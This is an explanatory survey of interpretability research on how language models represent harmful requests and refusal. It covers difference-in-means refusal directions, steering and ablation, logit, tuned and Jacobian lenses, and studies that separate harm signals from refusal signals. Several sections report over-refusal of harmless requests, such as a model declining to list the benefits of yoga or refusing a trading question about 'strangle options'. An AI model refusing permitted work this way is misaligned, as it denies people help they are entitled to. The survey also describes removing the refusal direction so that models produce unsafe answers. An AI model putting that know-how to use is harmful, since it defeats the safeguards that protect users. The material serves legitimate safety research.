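# Harm perception in language model activations and its link to refusal

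## Activations, directions and refusal

Harm perception in a language model is an internal state that varies with whether a request is harmful and that the model uses to judge the request. The term makes no claim about experience. It belongs to interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a neural network represent, and it matters mainly because of refusal. A chat model usually declines a request for a phishing email, so something in its computation must distinguish that request from an ordinary one. Researchers can look for that difference in open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. They can record such a model's activations, the vectors it computes as it processes text, and alter them to see what changes. Much of this work starts from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), which traced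 refusal in 13 open models to one direction in their activations.

### Tokens, layers and the chat template

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector of d numbers (d is 4096 in Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 32 of them in that model. Each layer does two things at every position. An attention step brings in information from earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, then processes the result:

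m = x + Attention(x and the vectors before it)

x(next layer) = m + MLP(m)

Both steps add their output to the existing vector. The running total at a position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies this total by its output vocabulary matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Researchers sometimes apply the same matrix to vectors from the middle of the network to read them as words, a method called the logit lens.

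A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector at its position can carry information about those tokens but not about later ones. Where in the prompt a researcher takes a measurement therefore matters a good deal.

A chat model's prompt also includes special tokens that the user didn't type. They come from the chat template, a fixed frame that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. In Llama 3, five template tokens follow the request: a marker that closes the user's turn, a three-token header that names the assistant, and a line break. Two positions come up often. The request-end token is the last token of the user's request and the first position whose vector can reflect the whole request. The reply-start token is the last token of the template, where the model computes the first word of its answer.

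Only a few template tokens separate the two positions, but they affect refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, gave three models the same harmful requests with and without the template tokens that normally follow. Llama 2 7B refused 100% of them with the tokens and 85.3% without. For Qwen2 7B the rate fell from 98.0% to 81.3%, and for Llama 3 8B from 96.0% to 58.9%. Zhao and colleagues infer that a model may not form its refusal signal until it has processed those tokens. The drop is a reason to examine the two positions separately, but it does not prove their inference, because removing the tokens also gives a chat model an unfamiliar prompt format, which could itself reduce refusal.

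### Directions and how to measure them

A direction is a vector in activation space that researchers use to measure or change how strongly a concept is present. This relies on the hypothesis that models represent many concepts, or features, linearly, so that more of a concept means a larger component along its direction. The table shows the basic operations, where r is a direction, u is r scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength of the change. The example uses x = (3, 4), u = (1, 0) and α = 2.

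| Operation | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Projection: how far x extends along the direction | x·u | 3 |
| Cosine similarity: how closely x and r point the same way, from −1 to 1 | x·r / (‖x‖ ‖r‖) | 0.6 |
| Steering: add the direction while the model runs | x + αu | (5, 4) |
| Ablation: remove the direction and leave the rest | x − (x·u)u | (0, 4) |

Intuition from two or three dimensions is misleading for cosines in thousands of dimensions. Two random directions in d dimensions have an average cosine of zero and a typical deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.016 for d = 4096. A cosine of 0.1 is about six times that typical deviation, but the directions are still 84 degrees apart, and one accounts for only 1% of the other's squared length. Zhao and colleagues report that the activations of refused requests had an average cosine of 0.57 with a refusal direction, while those of accepted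 requests averaged −0.14. The 1/√d figure does not apply to raw activations, which tend to share a large common component whatever the prompt.

The usual way to find a direction is the difference in means. A researcher runs the model on two sets of prompts, records the activation at one layer and one position, and subtracts one average from the other:

r = mean(x over harmful prompts) − mean(x over harmless prompts)

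Variation within each set tends to cancel out, while consistent differences between the sets remain, including unintended differences in topic, phrasing or length. The choice of sets also determines what the direction can mean. Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful with harmless prompts. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies the same method to Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, but contrasts prompts that get a refusal with prompts that do not. If a model refuses nearly everything harmful and answers nearly everything harmless, the two contrasts use almost the same sets of prompts, so the resulting vector alone does not show whether it tracks harm or refusal.

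A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations to predict a label, for example p(harmful) = σ(w·x + b), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The weights w are a direction. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Researchers can test use by steering, which adds a direction to see whether it can cause a behaviour, and by ablation, which removes the direction to see whether the behaviour depends on it. Steering strengths do not carry over between models. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) settled on a strength of α = 100 for Gemma 2 9B and α = 2.5 for Llama 3 8B, using directions of length 1.

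A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without labels. It is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, … and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, with most of the z equal to zero

Here b is a constant offset. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent, and researchers work out its meaning from the prompts on which it is active, meaning its z is above zero. Joad and colleagues, for instance, rank latents by how much more often they are active on harmful prompts that the model refused than on harmless prompts that it answered. A latent active on 80% of the first group and 5% of the second would score 0.75.

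### How chat models learn to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and at that stage it will continue a harmful passage much as it would any other. It learns to refuse in later training, which took two forms in the models that Arditi and colleagues examined. The developers of Qwen and Yi fine-tuned their models on example replies, including apologetic refusals of harmful requests. The developers of Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 used preference optimisation, which compares alternative replies and makes the preferred one more probable. Both methods act on the words of the reply and don't prescribe any internal representation of harm, so experiments are needed to find out whether a model has one.

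One by-product is that refusals become formulaic. Each model begins its refusals with one of a few phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", so Arditi and colleagues could estimate the chance of refusal from the probability of the first token alone. Another by-product is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

### The prompt sets

Four collections of prompts recur throughout this literature.

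- AdvBench, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, by Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), contains 500 harmful behaviours in the form of instructions.
- JailbreakBench, from Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, has 100 harmful requests in ten categories and 100 benign ones on the same topics.
- Alpaca, which Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, used to train a model of that name, supplies ordinary requests from 52,000 instructions with replies by an OpenAI model.
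- XSTest, from Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, has 250 harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about the best way to gut a fish, and 200 harmful counterparts.

Comparing harmful and harmless requests reveals more about harm when the requests are otherwise similar. An AdvBench request for a computer virus and an Alpaca request for a holiday speech differ in harm, but also in subject and vocabulary. JailbreakBench keeps the subject the same, for example by pairing a request for a fake charity's business plan with a request to describe businesses that have illegally used donations. XSTest instead keeps the vocabulary similar, pairing "kill a Python process" with "kill a person". In 2023, Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B, with its original system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), fully refused 38% of XSTest's harmless prompts, while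 GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%.

### One direction that mediates refusal

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took 128 harmful instructions from AdvBench and two similar collections, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca. They computed the difference in mean activations between the two sets at every layer and at every template token after the request. Each difference was a candidate direction, and they used another 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts to choose one per model.

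The chosen direction was the candidate whose ablation most reduced the odds of refusal on harmful prompts, subject to three conditions. Adding it had to make refusal more likely than not on harmless prompts. Ablating it had to leave the model's next-token predictions on harmless prompts nearly unchanged. It also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, a rule meant to exclude directions that only promote the word "I" at the start of an apology. In 9 of the 13 models, the chosen direction came from the reply-start token. In both Llama 3 models, it came from the marker that closes the user's turn, one token after the request ends, so the term "refusal direction" covers directions measured at somewhat different token positions.

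They tested the direction by removing it and by adding it. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful JailbreakBench requests. Ablating the direction at every layer and position reduced refusals, and the models produced unsafe answers. On 100 harmless Alpaca requests, which the models normally answer, adding the direction at a single layer caused refusals. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

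Removing the direction had little other effect that standard tests could detect. In the largest model of each family, scores on two tests of knowledge and reasoning and one of school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues note that some of its questions, such as those on stereotypes and conspiracy theories, are close to what models refuse.

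Removing the direction did not work equally well on every model. On 159 requests from HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, it raised the Qwen models' share of harmful answers from 7–10% to 78–84%. With the direction removed, the Llama 2 models gave harmful answers to 61–80% of the requests without their default system prompt, but to only 4–23% with it. That prompt contains safety guidelines, but giving the same text to the Qwen models made no significant difference, so its content does not explain the gap between the two families. In Llama 2, at least, something besides this direction can sustain refusal under some conditions.

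Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal, and their results across 13 models support this well as a claim about what controls refusal. They acknowledge that this leaves open what the direction represents, which might be "harm", "danger", or nothing with a simple name. The yoga reply fits any of these readings, since a model that represents yoga as dangerous would refuse in those words, and so might a model that has merely been pushed into refusing and produces the usual justification. Others have since questioned whether there is only one such direction. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work that found families of directions able to mediate refusal, and Joad and colleagues found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused.

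### Label, representation and refusal

Much of the confusion in this field comes from failing to distinguish whether a request is labeled harmful, whether the model represents it as harmful, and whether the model refuses it.

Whoever compiled the prompt set chose the label, and others may dispute that judgement. Chao and colleagues concede that some of their benign requests are borderline and that providers might disagree about whether a model should refuse them.

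Refusal is a property of the reply, and it is hard to score reliably. The common method searches for stock refusal phrases, but Arditi and colleagues give examples where this fails. One altered model began with an apology and then supplied the harmful outline anyway. Another, asked for proof that the Earth is flat, corrected the premise without using a refusal phrase. Arditi and colleagues therefore added a separate score for whether the reply was safe. Chao and colleagues tested how well automatic judges could tell whether an attack had succeeded. On 300 replies, a phrase-matching judge agreed with the majority verdict of three human experts 56% of the time, and a Llama 3 70B judge agreed 90.7% of the time.

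Many recent papers distinguish between a prompt's harmfulness label and the model's refusal. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) scores the prompt's harmfulness separately from whether the model refuses or complies, and Joad and colleagues sort prompts into four groups by whether they are harmful or harmless and refused or answered. Neither scheme captures whether the model represents a prompt as harmful, which must be measured inside the model with a separate direction or probe. Zhao and colleagues argue that a harmfulness direction exists and is distinct from the refusal direction.

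In one of their examples, Llama 3 8B declined to answer "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", a harmless question about a trading strategy. The model may have represented the question as a request for help with violence and refused for that reason, or it may have represented the question as harmless while the word "strangle" triggered a refusal by some other route. The user sees the same refusal in both cases, so distinguishing between them requires measuring the activations.

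## Reading a direction as words: the logit lens

A direction is a list of a few thousand numbers, and the numbers alone don't show what it represents. The logit lens translates a direction into words using the model's output vocabulary matrix, where each row is the output vector of one token. It ranks the tokens by how well their vectors line up with the direction. When researchers describe a refusal direction with words such as "illegal" or "forbidden", they are usually referring to such a ranking. The method takes one matrix multiplication and needs no labelled data, but its results are easy to over-interpret.

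### From an activation to words

The logit lens dates from a 2020 blog post about GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. With W for the output vocabulary matrix and x for the vector at the current position, the model's usual scoring step, which includes a normalisation, is

scores = W · norm(x after the last layer)

The lens applies the same steps to a vector from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

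scores at layer ℓ = W · norm(x after layer ℓ)

"Logit" is the technical name for such a score.

The logit lens is not guaranteed to work. A network could store its intermediate results in different coordinates at every layer and still produce the same output, and the lens would then return noise. It works as well as it does partly because each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it, which tends to keep the coordinates stable. In GPT-2, the earliest layers gave nonsense or guesses of roughly the right part of speech, and later layers gradually refined them. *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers* (Kongmanee, 2025) shows this on a sentence about a prominent figure in the field of artificial intelligence. At the word "field", the top prediction for the next token was "of" from an early layer onward, and its probability rose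 with depth.

As the example shows, the lens lists the tokens that a vector promotes as the next word. It does not describe the word the model has just processed. At the reply-start token of a harmful request, the lens applied to the late layers should therefore list tokens that open a refusal, whatever else the model represents there.

### From a direction to words

The lens works on a bare direction r in the same way. The score of a token is the dot product u·r, where u is the token's output vector. Steering shows what the score means. If a researcher adds αr to the activation just before the output matrix, the token's score becomes

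u·(x + αr) = u·x + α(u·r)

so, leaving normalisation aside, u·r is the amount by which each unit of steering raises the token's score. A direction that gives "illegal" a high score would push the model towards writing "illegal" if added at the very end of the network. Any claim about what the model perceives is an inference from that.

A model with three-dimensional activations and a four-word vocabulary is enough to show the arithmetic. Direction A is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and direction B is (0.2, 0, 0.98).

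| Word | Output vector | Score with A | Score with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| illegal | (1.0, 0.5, 0.1) | 1.10 | 0.30 |
| crime | (0.7, 0.7, −0.2) | 0.98 | −0.06 |
| garden | (−0.3, 0.4, −0.5) | 0 | −0.55 |
| sorry | (0.1, −0.2, 1.1) | −0.04 | 1.10 |

The top score for A is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.1 = 1.10. Going by these scores, A looks like a crime direction and B like an apology direction. The two have little in common, with a cosine of 0.16, but "illegal" still has the second-highest score for B. So a direction that mostly promotes an apology can have "illegal" among its top words.

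### Normalisation, sign and layer

Many current models normalise by dividing a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplying each coordinate by a learned weight γ:

norm(x) = (x / RMS(x)) ⊙ γ

where ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. Dividing every score by the same positive number leaves the ranking alone, so the length of a direction doesn't affect its reading. The weights can affect it. With γ = (0.5, 1.5, 1), direction A would score "crime" at 0.91 and "illegal" at 0.85, which reverses their order. The lengths of the output vectors matter too, because a token with a long vector tends to get extreme scores from any direction. Using cosines instead of dot products removes this effect, and in the example it narrows the lead of "illegal" over "crime" from 1.10 against 0.98 to 0.98 against 0.97. Kongmanee warns that a few tokens can dominate a reading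 without reflecting the vector underneath.

The sign of a direction depends on which average the researcher subtracts from which. Subtracting the harmful average from the harmless one gives the reverse of A, and the top word is then "sorry", with a score of 0.04. That score means almost nothing, but a list of top words published without scores would still show "sorry". Even a random direction has a top 20. A reading is convincing when the top words are related to one another and score well above the rest.

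A harder problem is that models may represent the same feature differently at different layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023) calls this representational drift and introduces a refinement of the logit lens partly because of it. The paper found that the original lens failed to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two open-weight models. The lens can also produce plausible words but rank the wrong one first. Suppose that an earlier layer of the toy model stores the content of A as (0, 0.8, 0.6), and that later layers move the first coordinate to the end to give (0.8, 0.6, 0). Applied at the earlier layer, the lens wrongly ranks "sorry" first at 0.50, ahead of "illegal" at 0.46 and "crime" at 0.44.

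The logit lens is most accurate in the last layers, where it avoids the drift, but a direction that separates refused requests from answered ones there may largely represent the first words of the reply. Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers for that reason.

### How refusal vectors read in three models

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, applied the lens to vectors that steer refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. For each model they computed a difference in means from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They chose the layer and template token much as Arditi and colleagues had, which gave layers 15, 12 and 20 respectively. For the two smaller models they also trained vectors directly, using two methods. Next-token prediction adjusts a vector until adding it makes the desired replies probable. Preference optimisation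 adjusts it until desired replies are more probable than undesired ones.

The Qwen vector is easy to read because almost everything in its top 20 concerns law or ethics. The list begins with "illegal", 合法 ("legal"), 违法 ("unlawful") and "unethical", and also includes "lawful", "ethical" and "safe". Words with opposite meanings occur in similar contexts, so a model may well give them similar output vectors. The list is therefore clearer evidence that the vector concerns legality than that it marks something as illegal.

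Other vectors are unreadable. The Llama difference in means gives "istan", "nowhere", "sympath" and "Raymond", and the Gemma vector from next-token prediction gives "disambiguazione", "httphttps" and "Lähteet". Both still control refusal. With its vector added, Llama answered 3% of harmless Alpaca requests, down from 100%, and Gemma answered 3%, down from 99%. Subtracting the vectors raised the share of unsafe answers on JailbreakBench from 2% to 85% in Llama and from 0% to 84% in Gemma. The readable Qwen vector had effects of about the same size, so a vector's readability is a poor guide to how strongly it affects refusal.

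Coordinates that contribute to the reading but hardly affect behaviour may partly explain this. When Cheng and colleagues set to zero all but the 4% of the Llama vector's coordinates with the largest estimated effect on the output, the vector still worked almost as well. The lens counts every coordinate, so those that matter for refusal may make up only a small part of each word's score. The vectors also work more similarly than their readings suggest. Vectors obtained by different methods for the same model had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits (the sets of connections that carried their effect) overlapped by roughly 90% or more.

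### Passing the vector through attention heads

A direction in the middle of a network reaches the output partly through later layers, so its effect may become readable only after those layers have transformed it. Cheng and colleagues analysed this transformation for attention. An attention step consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head first computes how much weight to give each earlier position. It then takes the normalised vector at each position, multiplies it by a value matrix and an output matrix, and adds the weighted results to the residual stream. The product of the two matrices, W_OV, determines what the head passes on from each position.

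Suppose a researcher adds the same steering vector s at every position. After normalisation, each position's vector contains s ⊙ γ, multiplied by some positive number. Every position contributes the same vector in a different amount, so the weighted sum contains a positive multiple of

(s ⊙ γ) W_OV

Cheng and colleagues call this the steering value vector of the head. The prompt affects its size but not its direction, so the words rank in the same order for every prompt. (Gemma 2 normalises again after attention, which brings in a second set of weights.) The table gives the first words on the unfiltered lists for the vector before and after it passes through one head.

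| Model and vector | The vector itself | After one attention head |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, next-token prediction | disambiguazione, httphttps, Lähteet | prohibition, ########., DockStyle, forbidding (layer 16) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, difference in means | istan, nowhere, sympath | forbidden, prohibited, neither, forbid (layer 15) |
| Qwen 3 8B, difference in means | illegal, 合法 ("legal"), 违法 ("unlawful") | 严禁 ("strictly forbidden"), 禁止 ("forbid"), forbidden, prohibited (layer 22) |

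Other heads in Qwen add the Russian отказ ("refusal") and the Korean 잘못 ("wrong"). This is evidence that the vector doesn't merely store English words from the prompts, although a multilingual model may give translations similar output vectors anyway.

These readings vary a lot in quality. Nearly all 20 words for the Qwen head in the table concern prohibition or legality. A head in layer 13 of Llama gives "dark" and "devil", but also "Monkey", "Helena" and "burg". The paper's figures look tidier than the full lists in its appendix because they show only words selected by hand from the top 20. For some heads, the words are readable only after the vector's sign is reversed. One Gemma head had an estimated effect that ran against the steering. Its original list was incoherent, but the reversed vector gave words about harm. Cheng and colleagues infer that this head removes such concepts during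 steering. That is plausible, but allowing either sign also doubles the chances of finding a meaningful list.

A head can add only certain vectors to the residual stream, because its matrices have far fewer internal dimensions than the model. Some heads might therefore produce "forbidden" for many different inputs. Passing random vectors, or steering vectors for unrelated concepts, through the same heads would show how much the reading depends on the refusal vector and how much on the head.

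The route through the heads is at least important for behaviour. When Cheng and colleagues removed the steering value vectors from all heads and left the rest of the steering in place, Llama answered 89% of harmless requests, up from 3% under full steering. The figure rose from 0% to 35% in Gemma and from 2% to 19% in Qwen. Holding the attention weights at their unsteered values weakened steering by only 8.83% on average across the three models and two prompt sets. This suggests that the vector mostly changes what the heads pass on and hardly depends on changing where they take it from. The removal covered heads with both readable and unreadable words, so it does not establish that the "forbidden" part caused the refusals. Keeping the vector out of the MLPs' inputs weakened steering by 45% on average, about as much as the 47% for the heads, but the paper does not translate the MLP route into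 words.

Heads also differ in the kinds of words they produce. In Qwen, one head in layer 20 gives "Reject" and "Forbidden", which fit a refusal, while one in layer 23 gives "endanger", "irresponsible" and 后果 ("consequences"), which fit a judgement about harm. Cheng and colleagues take this mixture as evidence that harmfulness and refusal are intertwined in refusal steering. But the mixture would be hard to avoid with their prompts, because the models refuse nearly all of the harmful ones.

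### Separate readings for harm and refusal

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, tried to separate the two before reading them. They worked with Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and began by identifying the attention heads most responsible for refusal. They could then run each prompt with these heads on or off, and trained two probes on the activations:

recognition axis: off(harmful) against off(harmless)

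execution axis: [on − off](harmful) against [on − off](harmless)

The recognition axis is meant to capture harm without refusal, because the refusal heads are turned off. The execution axis is meant to capture what those heads add on harmful prompts, beyond what they add on any prompt. If the search missed some heads that contribute to refusal, their signal would remain in the recognition axis, and the two axes would not fully separate harm from refusal.

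At the last layer, with harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, the recognition axes of Llama and Mistral gave words for forbidden subjects, such as "genital" and "victim". The execution axis gave "legal", "legality" and "I" in Llama, and "warning" in Mistral. Qwen2.5 gave mostly fragments of computer code on both axes, such as "*width" and "*sizeof", with an occasional ":NO" on the execution axis. Wu and colleagues also compared layers 5 and 15 in Llama and Qwen, where they found both axes unreadable.

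In Llama 3.1, at the last layer, the term "legal" came from the execution axis and was more closely tied to refusing than to recognising harm. The pronoun "I" beside it fits the opening of a refusal, and Wu and colleagues connect the axis to stock phrases of that sort. A researcher who contrasted harmful with harmless prompts in the usual way and saw legal terms at the top might well report that the model had recognised a crime, when the terms may reflect refusal instead.

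The words for the recognition axis may only describe the prompt set. When Wu and colleagues used MaliciousInstruct, a collection of procedural harmful requests, the top words changed to "ways" and "methods". They conclude that the axis adapts to the intent behind a request, but a simpler explanation is that the probe picked up how the requests were phrased. Neither word is about harm, and the harmless prompts came from general instruction collections that could easily differ in phrasing as well as content.

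Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen2.5 represents safety in a distributed form that does not map linearly onto the vocabulary. This may not hold for the whole Qwen family, since Cheng and colleagues obtained a clear reading from Qwen 3 8B. The studies used different model generations, layers and methods. A difference in means records the entire average shift between two sets, whereas a probe's weights emphasise whatever separates the sets most easily, which may not match any word in the vocabulary. The code fragments could therefore come from the probe as much as from the model.

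### What "illegal" might mean

Suppose a direction computed from harmful and harmless requests has "illegal" at the top of its list. The direction may represent the model's classification of the request as harmful. It may instead represent crime as the subject of the text, as it would for a history student's question about smuggling. Or it may represent an upcoming refusal, since refusals often contain the word "illegal".

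Each of these explanations would lead to a high score, because the lens compares the direction with the same output vector in every case. Computing the scores more precisely or for more words therefore cannot show which explanation is correct. All three may also be true of the same direction.

The neighbouring words hint at what a direction represents. "Sorry", "cannot" and "I" suggest a reply, "victim" suggests a subject, and "endanger" or "irresponsible" suggests an evaluation. But refusals often include evaluations, and a request about a crime is likely to involve both the subject and the judgement. The token position where the direction was found also helps a little. The token after the request-end token is part of the chat template, so a direction found at the request-end token is unlikely to be promoting the first word of a refusal. It could still carry information for a refusal that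 begins a few tokens later.

Settling this requires changing the request or the question. A researcher can compare the request with harmless ones that contain the same alarming words. Or they can use the reply inversion test, which asks the model whether a request could cause harm, so that a model that perceives harm should answer "yes" instead of refusing.

Kongmanee points out that a poor result from the logit lens does not mean the information is absent, and a probe may still recover it. The concept may have no single token, or later layers may use it without turning it into a word.

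### Better lenses

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues corrects for drift by learning a translation for each layer while the model itself stays fixed. The translation consists of a matrix A and an offset b, and training adjusts them until

W · norm(A x + b)

matches the model's final output as closely as possible. For a difference between two activations the offset cancels, so, normalisation aside, the score of a word for a bare direction becomes u·(A r). This should make earlier layers easier to read, but it may worsen the confusion between harm and refusal. The training target is what the model goes on to write. If a feature of the request reliably precedes a refusal, the tuned lens has every reason to translate it into the words of a refusal.

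Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report a related problem with the tuned lens. On prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step, it tended to skip ahead to the answer. Their alternative is the Jacobian lens, which they tested mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a small change in one vector changes another. For each layer they computed

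J = average of ∂(final vector at position t′) / ∂(vector at layer ℓ and position t)

over 1,000 prompts and over all positions t′ from t onwards. A word's score for a direction is then u·(J r), again leaving normalisation aside. If J changes nothing, this is the ordinary logit lens. In the toy example, J would be the matrix that moves each coordinate one place along. It would turn (0, 0.8, 0.6) back into (0.8, 0.6, 0), and "illegal" would return to the top at 1.10.

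The Jacobian lens measures a causal effect averaged over many contexts and over current and later positions, so a high score means that the vector makes the model more likely to use a word at some point, not necessarily next. Its readings agree closely with those of the logit lens in the last several layers, and in the middle layers it recovers words that the logit lens misses. Gurnee and colleagues still found the logit lens useful, though less reliable in earlier layers. Their Jacobian lens gives noisy results in roughly the first third of the network and identifies only concepts that have a single-token name.

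A word in a reading can stand for a concept that the model works with, even if the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In one of their experiments, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers for a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Exchanging the component for one concept with the component for another can show whether the model uses the concept. When they exchanged "spider" with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 such prompts, these exchanges produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

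A word can also appear in the readings without affecting the behaviour being studied. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eight passages, one of them in Spanish, and swapped the component for the passage's language with the component for another language, such as French. The model then named the wrong language and, when asked for a famous author in that language, gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the readings for both kinds of task but affected only the model's answers to the questions. "Illegal" might likewise appear whenever a model refuses without contributing to the refusal.

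The part of an activation that the Jacobian lens can express as words accounted for at most 10% of the variance at any layer. The continuation experiment suggests that much of the model's processing does not depend on this part. An unreadable direction could therefore control behaviour through that processing, although these results do not show whether refusal works this way.

The most relevant observation for harm perception comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who compared a model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. After that training, safety concerns appeared in the readings while the model was still processing the user's message, which makes it less likely that such words are only the opening of a reply already under way. The words could still come from the message's subject, since the same study found that merely mentioning a concept can bring it into the readings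 almost as strongly as an instruction to concentrate on it.

A reading of "illegal" also doesn't rule out that the model is preparing a refusal. The Jacobian lens is built from a vector's effect on what the model might later say, so it gives the same reading whether the model perceives that something is illegal or is ready to call it illegal. Gurnee and colleagues would not regard this as merely a flaw, because they argue that models reason with the same representations that they use to report. Replacing the "illegal" component with the "legal" one during a harmful request would test whether it matters for refusal. If the model then complied, the component would have a causal effect on refusal, but it could still be either a judgement of harm or a planned phrase.

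## Where a model encodes that a request is harmful

On requests that a model handles correctly, its harm signal and refusal signal occur together, so researchers can't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked for requests on which only one of the two occurs, using Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They found that activations reflect a request's harmfulness most clearly at the request-end token and the model's refusal most clearly at the reply-start token. They also found that steering with a direction taken at the request-end token changes the model's answer when it is asked whether a request could cause harm. The evidence for the difference between positions is fairly good, but the steering evidence is weaker, partly because a later attempt to reproduce it on a related model failed.

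### Requests that the model gets wrong

The model's errors, meaning harmful requests that it accepts and harmless ones that it refuses, can show whether its activations group by harm or by refusal. The activations for an accepted harmful request should resemble those for refused harmful requests if they group by harm, or those for accepted harmless requests if they group by refusal.

| Requests | Main sources | If activations group by harm, they resemble | If activations group by refusal, they resemble |
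|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | AdvBench, JailbreakBench | refused harmful | refused harmful |
| Harmless, accepted | Alpaca, XSTest | accepted harmless | accepted harmless |
| Harmful, accepted | AdvBench, JailbreakBench, SORRY-Bench | refused harmful | accepted harmless |
| Harmless, refused | XSTest | accepted harmless | refused harmful |

All three models refuse nearly everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, so Zhao and colleagues added SORRY-Bench to find harmful requests that the models accept. SORRY-Bench sorts harmful requests into 44 classes, and models often answer requests in some of them. They also ran each model on XSTest and collected the harmless prompts that it refused, such as the question about strangling options. They identified refusals by stock phrases, so the accepted groups may include some unusually worded refusals.

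### The clustering score

To decide which group a request resembles, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations of the refused harmful requests and those of the accepted harmless requests, at one layer and one token position. The two averages serve as the centres of the groups. The score of a new request with activation x is

s(x) = cos(x, centre of refused harmful) − cos(x, centre of accepted harmless)

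A positive score places the request nearer to the refused harmful group, and a negative score places it nearer to the accepted harmless one.

The scores can be small even when the groups are distinct, because activations share a large common component. Suppose the two centres are (3, 1) and (3, −1), where the first coordinate is the common component, and a new request has the activation (3, 0.5). Its cosines with the centres are 0.99 and 0.88. The score is only 0.10, but it is positive, so the request falls on the refused harmful side.

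Zhao and colleagues use zero as the dividing line but concede that the best threshold may lie elsewhere, since the groups probably overlap. Comparing the two error groups with each other needs no threshold, so it is more informative than the sign of either group's score. Accepted harmful requests should score higher than refused harmless ones if activations group by harm, and lower if they group by refusal.

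### Harm at the end of the request, refusal before the reply

The order did reverse between the two positions. At the request-end token, accepted harmful requests scored on average on the same side as refused harmful ones, and refused harmless requests on the same side as accepted harmless ones. This held for all three models and across most layers. At the reply-start token, requests instead grouped by whether the model refused them, so accepted harmful requests scored with accepted harmless ones and refused harmless requests with refused harmful ones. This grouping emerged in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2, which Zhao and colleagues tentatively attribute to the model's limited capability.

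They also checked the neighbouring positions, from just before the request-end token to the reply-start token, averaging the scores over layers 9 to 20. The request-end token was the only position where both error groups fell on the side that matched their harmfulness in all three models. Because the result depends on a single position, it could be confounded by which token happens to be there, among other features of the wording.

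Group averages can hide variation, so Zhao and colleagues also scored individual requests on Llama 2. They gave each request two scores, each averaged over all layers. The harm score is measured at the request-end token, using centres for harmful and harmless requests. The refusal score is measured at the reply-start token, using centres for refused and accepted requests. They call these scores the model's beliefs about harmfulness and refusal. For requests that the model handled correctly, the two scores rose and fell together. Harmless requests that the model refused had clearly negative harm scores. Many of the harmful requests that it accepted had positive harm scores, but not all did.

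The accepted harmful requests are weaker evidence at the request-end token than they seem. The paper's appendix describes a separate search for such requests at each position. For the request-end token, the search could include requests that a model answers when the template tokens are removed but may well refuse when they are present. The template tokens come after the request, so they don't change the activation at its end. Some of the "accepted" requests may therefore be ones that the model refuses in normal use, and their activations would probably be close to those of the other refused harmful requests. This problem affects the individual scores on Llama 2 less, because they place the same requests on both scales.

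The problem doesn't affect the refused harmless requests, but a shared style could pull them towards the accepted harmless centre, because they and some of the prompts that define that centre come from XSTest. The same style is present at the reply-start token, though, and there they fall on the refused harmful side. Style alone therefore doesn't explain the reversal.

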